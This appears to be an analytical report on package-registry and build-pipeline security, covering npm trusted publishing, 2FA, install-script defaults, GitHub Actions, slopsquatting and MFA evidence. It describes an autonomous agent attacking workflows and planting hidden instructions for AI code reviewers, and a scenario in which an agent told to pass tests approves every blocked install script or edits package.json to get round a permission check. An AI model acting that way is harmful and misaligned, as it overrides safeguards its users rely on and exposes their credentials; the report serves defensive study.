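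Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later and fixed it on 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless it is used to publish successfully within 48 hours, and the first successful publication ties it to the repository's permanent identity. An attacker would therefore have to claim the name within two days of the maintainer entering it. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had also tied older configurations to permanent identities. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

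Bloom argues that AI agents make this kind of flaw more dangerous because they install so many packages. It estimates that agents install about 70 a month on a typical company machine and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents encounter such packages, but not that this one contained malware. Bloom's estimates don't compare agents with people doing the same work, so they are weak evidence for how much agents add to the risk.

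### What other registries require

Registries differ widely in their 2FA rules, partly because many of them don't run their own login system. As of August 2026, the rules at some of the largest were:

| Registry | Whose accounts it uses | Who must use 2FA |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Its own | Anyone publishing, unless they use a token that skips it |
| PyPI (Python) | Its own | Everyone, since January 2024 |
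| NuGet (.NET) | Microsoft's | Everyone, since 2022 |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | Its own | Owners of packages with more than 180 million downloads |
| crates.io (Rust) | GitHub's | Nobody, under the registry's own rules |
| Maven Central (Java) | Its own, GitHub's or Google's | Nobody |
| Docker Hub (containers) | Its own | Nobody |

A registry whose users sign in with another company's accounts can still set its own 2FA rule. NuGet sends anyone without 2FA to Microsoft's enrolment page. Crates.io could check with GitHub whether a user has 2FA turned on, but it does not refuse users who lack it.

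Some registries rely on reviewers instead. Homebrew, which distributes command-line programs, accepts new versions as proposed changes to a code repository, so it has no separate publisher accounts. CRAN, the registry for the statistics language R, has a person review every package. Human review is easier for CRAN's 30,000 packages than it would be for npm's 5.7 million.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, more than two years before npm, and is one of the strictest registries on 2FA, but it still has to prepare for stolen tokens and hijacked workflows. A PyPI release can contain several files, for example for different operating systems, and maintainers could once add files to releases that were years old. An attacker could have used this to add a malicious file to a version that users had trusted for years. In July 2026, PyPI began refusing new files for releases more than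 14 days old. Seth Larson of PyPI, quoted in Willison (2026), knew of no case in which attackers had used this method, but he saw no technical obstacle to it, and the only reason he could see was that they had not thought of it.

The PyPI rule has little effect on honest maintainers, since few need to add files to old releases, and it works even if the thief has every credential. The thief can still publish a new version, but users and security scanners can notice it much more easily than a new file in an old release.

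### An agent at the maintainer's keyboard

npm requires "proof of presence" before it releases a staged package. When an agent operates the maintainer's computer, what this proves depends on the form of 2FA.

Suppose a malicious package has hijacked the agent on Ana's laptop. The agent can run the approval command or open npm's website and click the button. If Ana uses six-digit codes and keeps them in a password manager on the same laptop, the agent may be able to read the current code and enter it. The approval then shows only that something had access to her laptop. Developers who had already set up such codes could keep using them after npm stopped allowing new set-ups.

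A security key that needs a touch is much better, because the agent cannot touch it, but Ana can still approve a release that a hijacked agent has changed. She has asked the agent to release version 2.1.0, and it has added one line to the package. She expects the request, so she touches the key when it appears. Her touch proves that a person was there and agreed to something, but not that she knew what was in the release.

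Recovery codes are another weakness. According to the forum post on axios, a logged-in user could view them on npm's website. If that is still true, an agent with access to Ana's browser could copy a code and use it to log in without her key. The 72-hour hold would then prevent it from publishing immediately, giving Ana time to react if she notices the login.

GitHub advises maintainers to approve releases from a "trusted device". For someone who works with agents, that should mean a phone or a second computer that runs no agents. Ana would then see the package's details on npm's page rather than in a summary by the agent that built it. She would still have to find the extra line, which a tired maintainer could easily miss. In the September attack, the malicious code was one line in a 99-kilobyte file. npm could help by showing which files have changed since the last version and which have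 no counterpart in the repository.

Attackers already work hard to reach maintainers' machines. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog by a Node.js maintainer, describes a campaign in which someone posing as a professional contact asked the maintainer to install "review software" from a direct link. The campaign also targeted several other maintainers of very popular packages. A maintainer may recognise a suspicious conversation like this, but an agent that installs dozens of packages a month gives an attacker many more chances and may not mention any of the installs.

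### Maintainers without a supported build service

Trusted publishing on npm works only with the cloud services of GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI, so maintainers who build packages on their own servers or with another provider cannot use it. npm plans to support self-hosted runners (build machines that the maintainer provides).

PyPI has faced the same complaint. In *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens*, a copy of an online discussion, one commenter objects that only "the big boys" can become trusted publishers, and quotes PyPI's policy of supporting only services that a reasonable number of its users publish from. A short list limits risk, because a build service that lost control of its signing key would endanger every package that trusts it. But the list also favours large companies, and in npm's case one of those companies owns the registry.

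Self-hosted machines are also harder to trust, because they may keep whatever an earlier job left behind. The second wave of Shai-Hulud registered infected machines as self-hosted runners in order to control them.

After January 2027, these maintainers will be able to stage packages with a token and approve them with 2FA. This is arguably safer than direct trusted publishing, which both the Red Hat and September attackers used. The main drawback is the time it takes. A project that publishes a test version every night would need 365 approvals a year, and someone would have to replace the token at least four times. A similar project on GitHub's build service can keep publishing unattended.

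npm could reduce this burden without restoring the old tokens. For example, it could let a token publish test versions directly under a separate label that ordinary installations ignore, while releases for everyone else waited for approval. A thief could then still infect the people who test new versions, who are fewer but often include the project's own developers.

### Signatures from authors

Other critics want maintainers to sign each release themselves with a private key, so that users' machines could refuse any package without the right signature. Linux distributions have signed packages since the 1990s. A commenter quoted by InfoQ says npm has for a decade rejected proposals for author signatures, even optional ones.

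The same commenter described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. The domain's new owner can receive password-reset messages and potentially publish to everyone who uses the package, in this case about 70,000 companies. npm's 72-hour hold would not help much, because the attacker doesn't need to change the email address and would receive any alert. 2FA would still be an obstacle if the author had turned it on, and an author's signature would be a stronger one because buying the domain doesn't provide the signing key.

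Another commenter replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish updates and updates take time to reach users. If attackers control the build system, it will sign their package too. This is a good objection to storing keys on build servers, where they would in effect be permanent publishing credentials. It is a weaker objection to a key that the author keeps on a separate device and uses only after checking the finished package.

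Signing a release on a separate device is much like approving a staged package. Both require the maintainer to check the release first, and a careless maintainer can sign or approve malware. But users have to trust npm to record and enforce an approval, whereas they could check an author's signature even if an attacker had taken over npm.

Lost keys are the main practical problem. With 5.7 million packages on npm, some authors will lose their keys every week, and npm would need a way for them to register new ones. Attackers would try to exploit that process, as they now exploit email changes and recovery codes. Users' machines would also need a way to check which key belongs to which author. Maven Central already requires a signature on every file, but a user learns very little from a valid signature if the key is unknown.

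Author signatures would probably be most useful as an option for widely used packages whose maintainers can look after a key. npm could let these maintainers register a key and have its install command refuse unsigned versions of their packages. It could require public notice and a wait of several weeks before replacing a lost key, which would seriously inconvenience the maintainer but give users time to object to a takeover.

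## npm 12 and GitHub Actions: safer defaults for installing and building

A malicious release does harm only when a machine runs it, and until July 2026 installing an npm package was often enough to run its code. That summer, GitHub changed several defaults in npm and in GitHub Actions, its service for running workflows, so that untrusted code no longer runs automatically in some of the places attackers had relied on.

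### What npm install used to run

Before npm 12, when Ana's agent ran `npm install`, npm also ran the install scripts of every package it fetched, often several hundred packages. Many of these scripts do legitimate work, such as compiling code for the user's machine or downloading a browser for testing.

An install script had the same rights as the agent that started the installation. The Shai-Hulud worm used those rights to steal credentials, and could do so even if the victim's program never used the infected package.

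*Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (SC Media, 2026) describes an attack on 11 July 2026, three days after npm 12 came out, in which a script collected cloud credentials, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI coding tools. npm 12 skips this kind of script unless the project has approved it, so the people at risk were probably those still using older versions, although SC Media says the attack bypassed npm's recent security improvements.

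### Three defaults reversed

GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* lists three things that npm used to do automatically and now does only with the project's permission:

- **Running dependencies' install scripts.** This includes a compiling step that npm used to start whenever it found a file called binding.gyp. According to Gooding, attackers had begun using that step because some scanners checked only for declared scripts. The project's own scripts still run.
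- **Fetching packages from git repositories.** GitHub explains that such a package could bring a settings file that replaced the git program with another one. This let it run code even if the user had turned install scripts off.
- **Fetching packages from other web addresses.** In a campaign called PhantomRaven, attackers published more than 200 packages that looked mostly harmless on npm but fetched further code from the attackers' own server during installation.

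JFrog's *npm v12’s Biggest Security Change* estimates how much malware these changes affect. Of the malicious npm packages that the security company found over the previous year, 46 per cent used install scripts, about 3.5 per cent used git repositories and about 3.5 per cent used remote addresses. The remaining 47 per cent used methods that npm 12 does not block.

The changes probably prevent more than half of the harm. JFrog counts a package that nobody installed the same as a worm, and Gooding reports that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation.

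npm was late to make this change. pnpm, a rival client that installs from the same registry, turned dependencies' scripts off in January 2025. blog.stephane-robert.info points out that Composer, the equivalent tool for PHP, never ran them at all.

### One install, before and after

Suppose installing sort-messages also installs 213 other packages, two of which have install scripts. The script in one, fast-hash, compiles some code and is harmless. An attacker took over the other, date-words, yesterday and added a script that steals tokens.

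With npm 11, both scripts run. The agent sees a successful installation, and the attacker has Ana's tokens. Recent releases of npm 11 also list the scripts that nobody has reviewed, but Debian's copy of the manual describes this list as "advisory" because the scripts run anyway.

With npm 12, neither script runs, and the agent sees something like this:

```
added 214 packages in 6s

2 packages had install scripts blocked:
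  fast-hash@6.0.0   (install: node-gyp rebuild)
  date-words@3.1.4  (preinstall: node setup.js)
```

The installation still counts as a success. The help-desk program will fail later, when it tries to load the part of fast-hash that npm never compiled. Ana can look at the two scripts, approve the first and deny the second. npm records her decisions in the project's package.json file, which she shares with her colleagues:

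```
"allowScripts": {
  "fast-hash@6.0.0": true,
  "date-words": false
}
```

The approval covers only version 6.0.0, so if someone takes over fast-hash and publishes a malicious version 6.0.1, npm will skip the new version's script. JFrog warns that future versions may inherit an approval, but by default this risk applies mainly to approvals that name a package without a version. According to npm's manual, the approval command writes these if the user asks for them, or if the project's records don't let npm verify the version.

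Approving each version separately adds work at every update. On a build server, where the warning may go unread, a stricter setting makes the installation fail instead of skipping an unreviewed script.

### Outsiders' code in privileged workflows

Workflows on GitHub have a similar problem. Anyone can copy a public project, change the copy and propose the change to the maintainers. The project's workflows then test the proposal, which may involve running the stranger's code.

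Such a workflow usually runs on the `pull_request` trigger, which gives it few privileges when the proposal comes from an outsider. Some jobs need the project's own token and secrets, which the `pull_request_target` trigger provides. If a workflow with that trigger fetches and runs the proposed code, the outsider's program can use those secrets. GitHub (2026) calls `pull_request_target` one of the most commonly misused triggers in Actions and blames this pattern for several supply-chain attacks.

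On 18 June, GitHub released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard step for fetching code. By default, it no longer fetches code from an outsider's pull request under this trigger. Maintainers who need the old behaviour must add a setting called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

GitHub also planned to add the refusal to older versions on 16 July but postponed the change. InfoQ reports that the older versions now have it. Projects get this update automatically if they follow a major version, such as version 4, but not if they specify an exact release or commit. Security guides recommend specifying an exact commit because it prevents tampering, so projects that follow this advice have to update by hand.

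The refusal covers only the most common mistake. A workflow can still fetch a stranger's code with an ordinary git command or from an unrelated repository. Workflows triggered by comments can also still fetch it, because the change does not apply to them.

The second change concerns caches, where workflows save files such as downloaded packages for later runs. Previously, a workflow could write to the main branch's cache even if any outsider could start it. An attacker could put a tampered file there and wait for the project's release workflow, which had access to publishing credentials, to load it. Hive Security reports that in May 2026, an attacker combined a poisoned cache with the risky trigger and another weakness to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages.

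Since 26 June, workflows that outsiders can start have had read-only access to that cache, as GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains. Workflows that start on a push or a schedule can still write to it. An affected workflow logs a warning and continues without saving, so the usual effect is a slower run. GitHub enforces this on its own servers, so projects that specify exact versions are protected too.

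### An agent that attacked workflows

In late February and early March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for weak workflows and attacked them. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, identified at least seven targets, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The OpenSSF advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) also calls the campaign autonomous, but it is unclear how closely a person directed it.

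Counts of the successful attacks range from four to six. The worst hit Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The attacker stole a personal access token from a workflow and used it 19 minutes later to change the repository directly. According to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026), the attacker then made the repository private and deleted 178 releases. Sharma adds that the same token let the attacker upload a suspicious file to Trivy's extension on a marketplace.

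Datadog, a monitoring company, fared much better. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that the agent ran code in a workflow that could write to one of Datadog's repositories, but managed only a harmless commit on a new branch. Datadog's rules protected the main branch and the release tags, and no critical secrets were at risk. Datadog's AI reviewer raised an alert within a minute of the first proposal, and staff merged a fix about eleven hours later. The agent got its code running in less than 20 minutes, so the restrictions on the workflow mattered more than the quick alert.

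The attacker also tried to hijack AI agents that reviewed code or sorted bug reports for two of the projects. Both times, Claude recognised the hidden instructions and ignored them. One project had also limited which commands its AI reviewer could run, which would have made the attack harder even if Claude had followed the instructions. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows that used Anthropic's tool for running Claude, so attackers have many similar targets.

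InfoQ attributes three of five successful attacks to the combination of trigger and checkout that GitHub has since blocked by default. The new default might have stopped fewer than three, because Sharma found that a comment started the vulnerable workflow at one target, the Akri project. The other attacks exploited workflows that inserted strangers' text into commands, which the new default does not prevent.

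### A day, three days or no delay

A cooldown is a waiting period before a tool installs or proposes a newly published version. The main tools for npm packages have different defaults:

| Tool | Default wait | Available since | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm | 24 hours | September 2025, on by default since April 2026 | Installing a new version |
| npm | None, but users can set one | February 2026 | Installing a new version |
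| Dependabot | Three days | On by default since July 2026 | Proposing an update |

Dependabot's delay is the longest but covers the least. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that the delay applies only to routine updates that Dependabot proposes, while security updates go out immediately. If Ana's agent runs `npm install` itself, it can still get a version published a minute earlier.

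Waiting can help because researchers usually catch malicious versions of popular packages quickly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. npm removed the malicious versions after about two hours, so a one-day wait would have kept them out. GitHub also cites a review of 21 well-known attacks, in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases.

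Well-known attacks mostly involve popular packages, which many people watch, but malware in obscure packages can last much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. No practical cooldown would stop a package that goes unnoticed for months.

The cooldown runs from the publication of each version, so an attacker cannot avoid it by publishing a harmless version first. In June 2026, attackers released a clean copy of a date library and added malware in the next version a day later. The cooldown would have started again with that second version.

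The main argument against waiting is that it also delays fixes. A user with a 24-hour cooldown stays exposed to a serious flaw in a package for an extra day. Dependabot avoids this by exempting security updates. Other tools let users exempt particular packages, but an attacker who takes over an exempt package faces no delay.

If everyone waited to install new releases, attacks might also take longer to notice. Security companies reduce this risk by scanning releases without waiting for users to install them. OpenSourceMalware's *The Pros and Cons of NPM v12's Security Improvements* mentions products that can flag a malicious version six minutes after publication. But malware that only users would have noticed could go undetected for longer.

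In the debate InfoQ reports, one commenter called the cooldown the "lowest tech solution" imaginable for a company with GitHub's ability to analyse code. Another replied that a delay still works when attackers learn to disguise their code, and gives scanners time to catch up.

npm could reasonably copy pnpm's one-day default. Very few tasks need a release that is less than a day old, and an agent is unlikely to know whether its task is one of them. Ana could override the delay when she needs an urgent fix.

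### Packages that exist only in a model's answer

A cooldown does little against an attacker who publishes a package months before anyone asks for it. AI agents make this attack easier because language models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that don't exist. An attacker can prompt a model with many programming questions, collect these names, publish malware under one of them and wait for somebody's agent to install it. Seth Larson of PyPI named this "slopsquatting" in April 2025, according to *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025).

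In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. An earlier study using the same questions found averages of 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones in 2024. The best models have therefore barely improved, but the one open model in the new test did about as well as the commercial ones.

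These rates depend heavily on the task. Raj and Sahu's *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine. The models invented package names in 0 to 10 per cent of routine tasks, but in 40 to 73 per cent of tasks designed to induce this. Agents should do better than Churilov's models, which answered from memory. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* found that coding agents with live web search invented fewer names.

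An invented name is harmless until someone registers it, because the installation fails. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, people registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Suppose an agent names 350 packages a month from memory and invents 4 per cent of them, or 14 names. If about 1 per cent of those have been registered, the agent will come across a registered one roughly every seven months, and that package may well be harmless. The risk to one developer is small, but an attacker can wait for any of millions of developers to install the package.

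Some names are much more useful to attackers than others. All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model. The models also suggested at least 23 names that malware had previously used.

A registry can make these names harder to use:

- It can keep the names of removed malware out of circulation. npm had put placeholders on 13 of those 23 names.
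- It can block names that models often invent. PyPI has a list of prohibited names, but when Churilov reported the shared names to PyPI in April, 41 were still open to anyone.
- It can check its logs for missing packages that clients keep requesting. These are the names an attacker would most like to have, and the registry can see the requests before the attacker does.
- It can examine new packages whose names closely resemble existing ones. Just over half of the 104 shared names were one character away from a real package. A broad ban would block many honest authors, since npm already has millions of names.

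Model developers can also help. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is writing them. But checking only that a package exists stops working once an attacker has registered the name. Half of the names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged as suspicious were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An agent should therefore also check a package's age, who publishes it, and whether other projects use it.

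### Malware that waits for the import

npm 12 stops a package from running code during installation, but not afterwards. Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* points out that some of a package's code runs as soon as a program imports it, even if the program never calls any of its functions. Agents usually install a package in order to use it, and often run the project's tests straight away. For a package that the program imports, the new default may therefore delay the malware by only a minute.

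The default helps more with packages that the program never loads, and on machines that install packages without running the program. A company can benefit more by installing packages on one machine and running tests on another that has no credentials.

It is too early to say how much attackers have changed their methods. The jscrambler attack in July still used an install script. In September, the indexed-btree package avoided install scripts and hid its malicious loader in code that runs after installation, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). The malicious code in the September attack that abused trusted publishing also ran only when the user started the program. These two cases are consistent with attackers adapting, but JFrog found that nearly half of malicious packages already avoided the blocked methods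 before npm 12 came out. A similar count for the year after the release would be much better evidence.

Microsoft's experience with the VS Code editor suggests that attackers may not need to adapt quickly to safer defaults. In January 2026, Microsoft stopped the editor from automatically running tasks that came with a project. According to OpenSourceMalware, North Korean attackers kept using malicious tasks because many developers, or their other tools, had turned automatic running back on.

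Many installations will also keep using older versions of npm. npm comes with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, so many people get a new version only when they update Node.js. In July, the npm team hoped Node.js 24 and 26 would include npm 12, but the Node.js team would make that decision. Build servers can keep an old version for years, and an agent normally uses whatever version is installed on the machine.

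There seem to be no public figures for how many people use npm 12. npm could publish them fairly easily, because its client normally includes its version in the user-agent string. Without them, nobody outside npm can tell whether a lull in attacks is due to the new default or something else.

### An agent told to make the build pass

Suppose Ana tells her agent to make the help-desk program's tests pass. They fail because npm skipped the script that compiles fast-hash. The agent finds the warning and runs `npm approve-scripts --all`, which approves every script awaiting review, including the one in date-words. When the agent reinstalls the packages, the tests pass, but the date-words script also runs and gives the attacker Ana's tokens.

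OpenSourceMalware expects developers to start taking this shortcut too, approving scripts by reflex because popular packages such as esbuild (200 million downloads a week) and sharp (60 million) use them. Agents don't tire of warnings, but an agent told to fix the tests may approve a script without treating that as a separate decision. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents approve everything. Research on overeager agents suggests that the rate would depend heavily on the harness, especially on whether it stops to ask the user.

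Ana can deny scripts she already knows are malicious, and npm's manual says these denials survive a blanket approval. But she would have to know about date-words in advance, and npm's `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts` option overrides even her denials.

A harness could require a person's permission for both commands. The agent could get around this by editing package.json directly, so the project should also require a maintainer to review any change to the list of approved scripts. The review would protect the shared build server but not Ana's laptop, where the script would run before anyone reviewed the change. To protect the laptop, the agent should install packages in a container that holds none of her credentials.

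npm could also make it easier to review scripts. Its list shows the command that each script runs, but not what the command does. Gooding describes a proposal for a report that would show whether a script contacts the network, reads environment variables or writes outside its own folder, and whether it has changed since the last approved version. With that report, Ana or her agent could see that fast-hash only compiles code, while date-words reads her environment variables and contacts an unfamiliar server.

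## Do defaults change breach rates? Evidence from Microsoft accounts and leaked secrets

npm 12 and GitHub's new workflow rules rely on people keeping the settings that come with a product. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, traces this idea to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which argued that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. Ruohonen reviewed 148 papers on safe defaults and found a varied field "without much traditional empirical evidence".

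Most of the useful figures come from companies that run login systems or sell tools for finding leaked credentials. These companies have data nobody else has, but they have a commercial interest in the results.

### Microsoft turns on MFA for new organisations

Microsoft's login service for organisations, formerly called Azure Active Directory, gives each customer a tenant, a separate set of accounts that the customer's own administrators manage. Microsoft began offering these customers multifactor authentication (MFA, also called 2FA) in 2014, but by the most optimistic measurement, only 9 per cent of organisational users ever logged in with it (Weinert, 2020, *Introducing security defaults*).

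In October 2019, Microsoft introduced "security defaults" for new tenants. These settings require every user to register for MFA, but users need the second factor mainly when they log in from a new device or program. The settings also block older login methods that don't support MFA.

By January 2020, Microsoft had turned the defaults on in more than 60,000 new tenants, and a few hundred, or less than 1.5 per cent, had opted out. Most of these opted out to use Conditional Access, a tool for writing more detailed login rules, so many of them probably still required MFA.

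These tenants were at most three months old, and a new organisation has few old programs that a stricter login could break. The 9 per cent is also a share of users, not tenants. But these differences are too small to explain the gap between 9 per cent and more than 98 per cent, so the default almost certainly changed what organisations did. It is harder to establish whether it reduced break-ins.

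### Eighty per cent less than whom?

By May 2022, security defaults protected more than 30 million organisations. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reported that these organisations had 80 per cent less compromise than tenants overall.

Microsoft did not choose at random which tenants got the defaults, so other differences between tenants could bias this comparison in either direction. Most of the protected tenants were new. Older tenants have had more years in which their users' passwords could leak, and they are more likely to depend on old software. Many new tenants may also be trial accounts that hold nothing worth stealing. On the other hand, Weinert describes organisations without security staff as often the most vulnerable, and they are also the most likely to keep the defaults.

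Weinert also does not say whether the figure counts compromises per organisation or per account. If it is per organisation, small tenants would do better simply because they have fewer accounts that could be compromised.

The comparison also understates the difference between protected and unprotected tenants, because the overall population includes the protected ones. Suppose the overall rate is 10 compromises per 1,000 tenants and the protected rate is 2 per 1,000, which is 80 per cent lower. If half of all tenants are protected, the unprotected half must have a rate of 18 per 1,000, so the protected rate is 89 per cent lower than theirs. If only a quarter are protected, the figure is 84 per cent. Correcting for this overlap would not make the two groups any more alike.

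MFA was also only part of the package, which blocked older login methods too. Microsoft had found that blocking them was associated with a 67 per cent lower risk of compromise, so this may account for some of the 80 per cent.

Microsoft could have run a much better test in 2022, when it began extending the defaults to older tenants. It started with those that had no Conditional Access rules, had never used security defaults and were not actively using old login programs. Administrators could postpone the change for 14 days or refuse it. If Microsoft had picked at random which eligible tenants went first, it could have compared their breach rates with those of tenants still waiting. No such comparison seems to be public.

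The test would not have needed many accounts. If 1 per cent of accounts were compromised without the default and 0.5 per cent with it, a trial with about 4,700 accounts in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial that assigned whole organisations to each group would need more accounts, because accounts in the same organisation tend to have similar outcomes.

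### How Microsoft estimated the effect of MFA

Microsoft often claims that more than 99.9 per cent of hacked accounts lack MFA. This figure is misleading by itself because it depends on how many users have MFA. If only 9 per cent do, 91 per cent of hacked accounts would lack MFA even if it had no effect. At that adoption rate, Microsoft's figure still implies that accounts with MFA are about 99 per cent less likely to be hacked than accounts without it.

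Meyer, Burt and colleagues at Microsoft tried to measure the risk directly in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* They studied business accounts with suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. This was hard because a login provider does not know how many accounts attackers have taken over. Users often change their password without telling anyone, and specialists cannot review billions of accounts by hand.

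They used the benchmark-multiplier method, which comes from research on things people tend to hide, such as drug use. Suppose a city's clinics treat 500 people for addiction, and a survey suggests that 10 per cent of all addicted people in the city have been to a clinic. Multiplying the benchmark (500) by the multiplier (1 ÷ 0.10 = 10) gives an estimate of about 5,000 addicted people.

In the Microsoft study, the benchmark is the number of compromised accounts that specialists found by reviewing logs. Meyer and colleagues estimated from random samples what share of all compromised accounts this represented, then divided by that share:

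| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts that specialists found | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of the total (95% interval) | 2.20–3.01% | 0.18–0.26% |
| Estimated total of compromised accounts | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of all accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22 per cent. Using the least favourable ends of both intervals gives about 98.9 per cent.

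The method assumes that the specialists judged the accounts correctly and that the random samples are representative. The result also depends heavily on a good estimate of the share of compromised accounts that the specialists found in each group. They found ten times as many compromised accounts without MFA as with it, but the estimated totals differ by a factor of 119 because the specialists are estimated to have found a twelve times larger share of the compromised accounts with MFA.

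The totals and rates imply roughly 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without. If the specialists had found the same share in both groups, the reduction would have been about 91 per cent. A larger share for MFA accounts is plausible, perhaps because a failed MFA challenge draws attention to an account. But this is difficult to check because Meyer and colleagues give little detail on how they identified the compromised accounts in the random samples.

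The groups also differ in more than MFA use. Administrators decide whether to require MFA, and those who do probably protect their accounts better in other ways.

The study's second estimate largely avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues examined 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords over the 30 days before Microsoft discovered each leak. Attackers had tried the leaked password on 7,861 accounts with MFA, and MFA stopped 98.56 per cent of these attacks. This estimate has no comparison group, but it doesn't really need one, because an attacker with the right password would usually have got in without MFA.

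The type of MFA made some difference. Text-message codes failed in 1.66 per cent of cases, compared with just under 1 per cent for Microsoft's app. The type of attacker probably matters more. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study by Doerfler and colleagues, in which login challenges stopped every automated attack but only 76 per cent of targeted ones.

### From the control to the default

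Meyer and colleagues conclude that companies should turn on MFA by default. The advice is sensible, but they measured how MFA affects accounts that have it. The effect of a default also depends on how many more people use MFA because of it.

Suppose MFA lowers an account's risk of compromise by a fraction *e*, and a default raises the share of accounts using MFA from *a* to *b*. The number of compromises then falls by the fraction *e*(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *ea*).

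Suppose 10,000 accounts would suffer 100 compromises a year without MFA, and *e* is 0.99. If 9 per cent of the accounts use MFA, there are about 91 compromises. A default that raises this share to 99 per cent leaves about 2, preventing 89. If 95 per cent already used MFA, there would be about 6 compromises before the change, and the same default would prevent about 4.

The formula assumes that MFA works as well for people who get it by default as for those who chose it. This may be too optimistic, because someone who never asked for MFA may pick the weakest method or approve login requests without reading them.

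Google provides the closest thing to a test of the default itself. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports that Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in its version of 2FA, and that compromises among them fell by 50 per cent. These people had not volunteered, so the result does not simply reflect the habits of careful users.

It is still not a clean experiment, because Google chose the accounts, and HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts* (2022) notes that they had to be suitably configured already. It is also unclear what Google compared. Kim describes a decrease among the enrolled users, which sounds like a comparison over time, but 9to5Google (2022) quotes the company as comparing them with people who were not enrolled.

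One likely reason the reduction was only 50 per cent, rather than 99 per cent, is that Google was already asking for extra proof when a login looked suspicious, which left fewer compromises for the default to prevent. Microsoft credits similar checks with cutting the compromise rate of its consumer accounts to a sixth between 2014 and 2019. A service without such checks could benefit considerably more than Google did.

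A registry could reasonably expect an MFA default to prevent many account takeovers, though not the misuse of stolen access tokens.

### Twenty-eight million new secrets

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets (passwords, keys and access tokens) in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34 per cent from 2024. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets, so it has a commercial interest in reporting high totals.

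The number of public commits grew by 43 per cent in the same year, so secrets per commit fell by about 6 per cent. The record total mostly reflects people and their agents committing more code. The growth figure for secrets also depends on GitGuardian's revision of its 2024 count from 23.8 million to about 21 million, after it improved its filter for false alarms.

GitGuardian also found a leak rate of 3.2 per cent in commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5 per cent for all public commits. It would be easy to conclude that agents leak secrets twice as often as people, but there are several other explanations for the gap:

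- **Size.** From April, commits made with Claude Code had about twice as many lines as others, so the rate per line may have been similar.
- **Type of project.** A new application that connects to several paid services needs more keys than a small correction to an old one. Over half of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first public commit that year, and beginners may also be more likely to use an agent.
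- **Labels.** GitGuardian recognises these commits by a line naming Claude as co-author, which users can remove. The 1.5 per cent therefore includes unlabelled agent work. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found explicit signs of AI in 5.3 per cent of commits to widely used packages in July 2026, which is a minimum for the same reason.

Claude Code's rate also fell from a peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August to 13 in December, about the same as the rate for people. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had already begun to drop by then. The annual figure of 3.2 per cent is slightly higher than the August peak, so GitGuardian cannot have counted both in the same way.

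### Why old secrets still work

GitGuardian's most useful finding for token defaults is that most of the leaked secrets it found working in 2022 still worked years later. Nearly 70 per cent worked when it retested them in January 2025, and more than 64 per cent worked a year after that. For secrets from 2025, the share still working was 77 per cent, according to GitGuardian's summary page. This suggests that owners who do not cancel a leaked secret fairly soon rarely do so later.

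One reason is that cancelling a secret can break every program that uses it. Developers also misunderstand how to fix a leak. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* examined more than 22,000 working secrets on two other code hosts, GitLab and Bitbucket. Most developers who tried to fix a leak overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history. None of this stops someone who has already copied the secret from using it.

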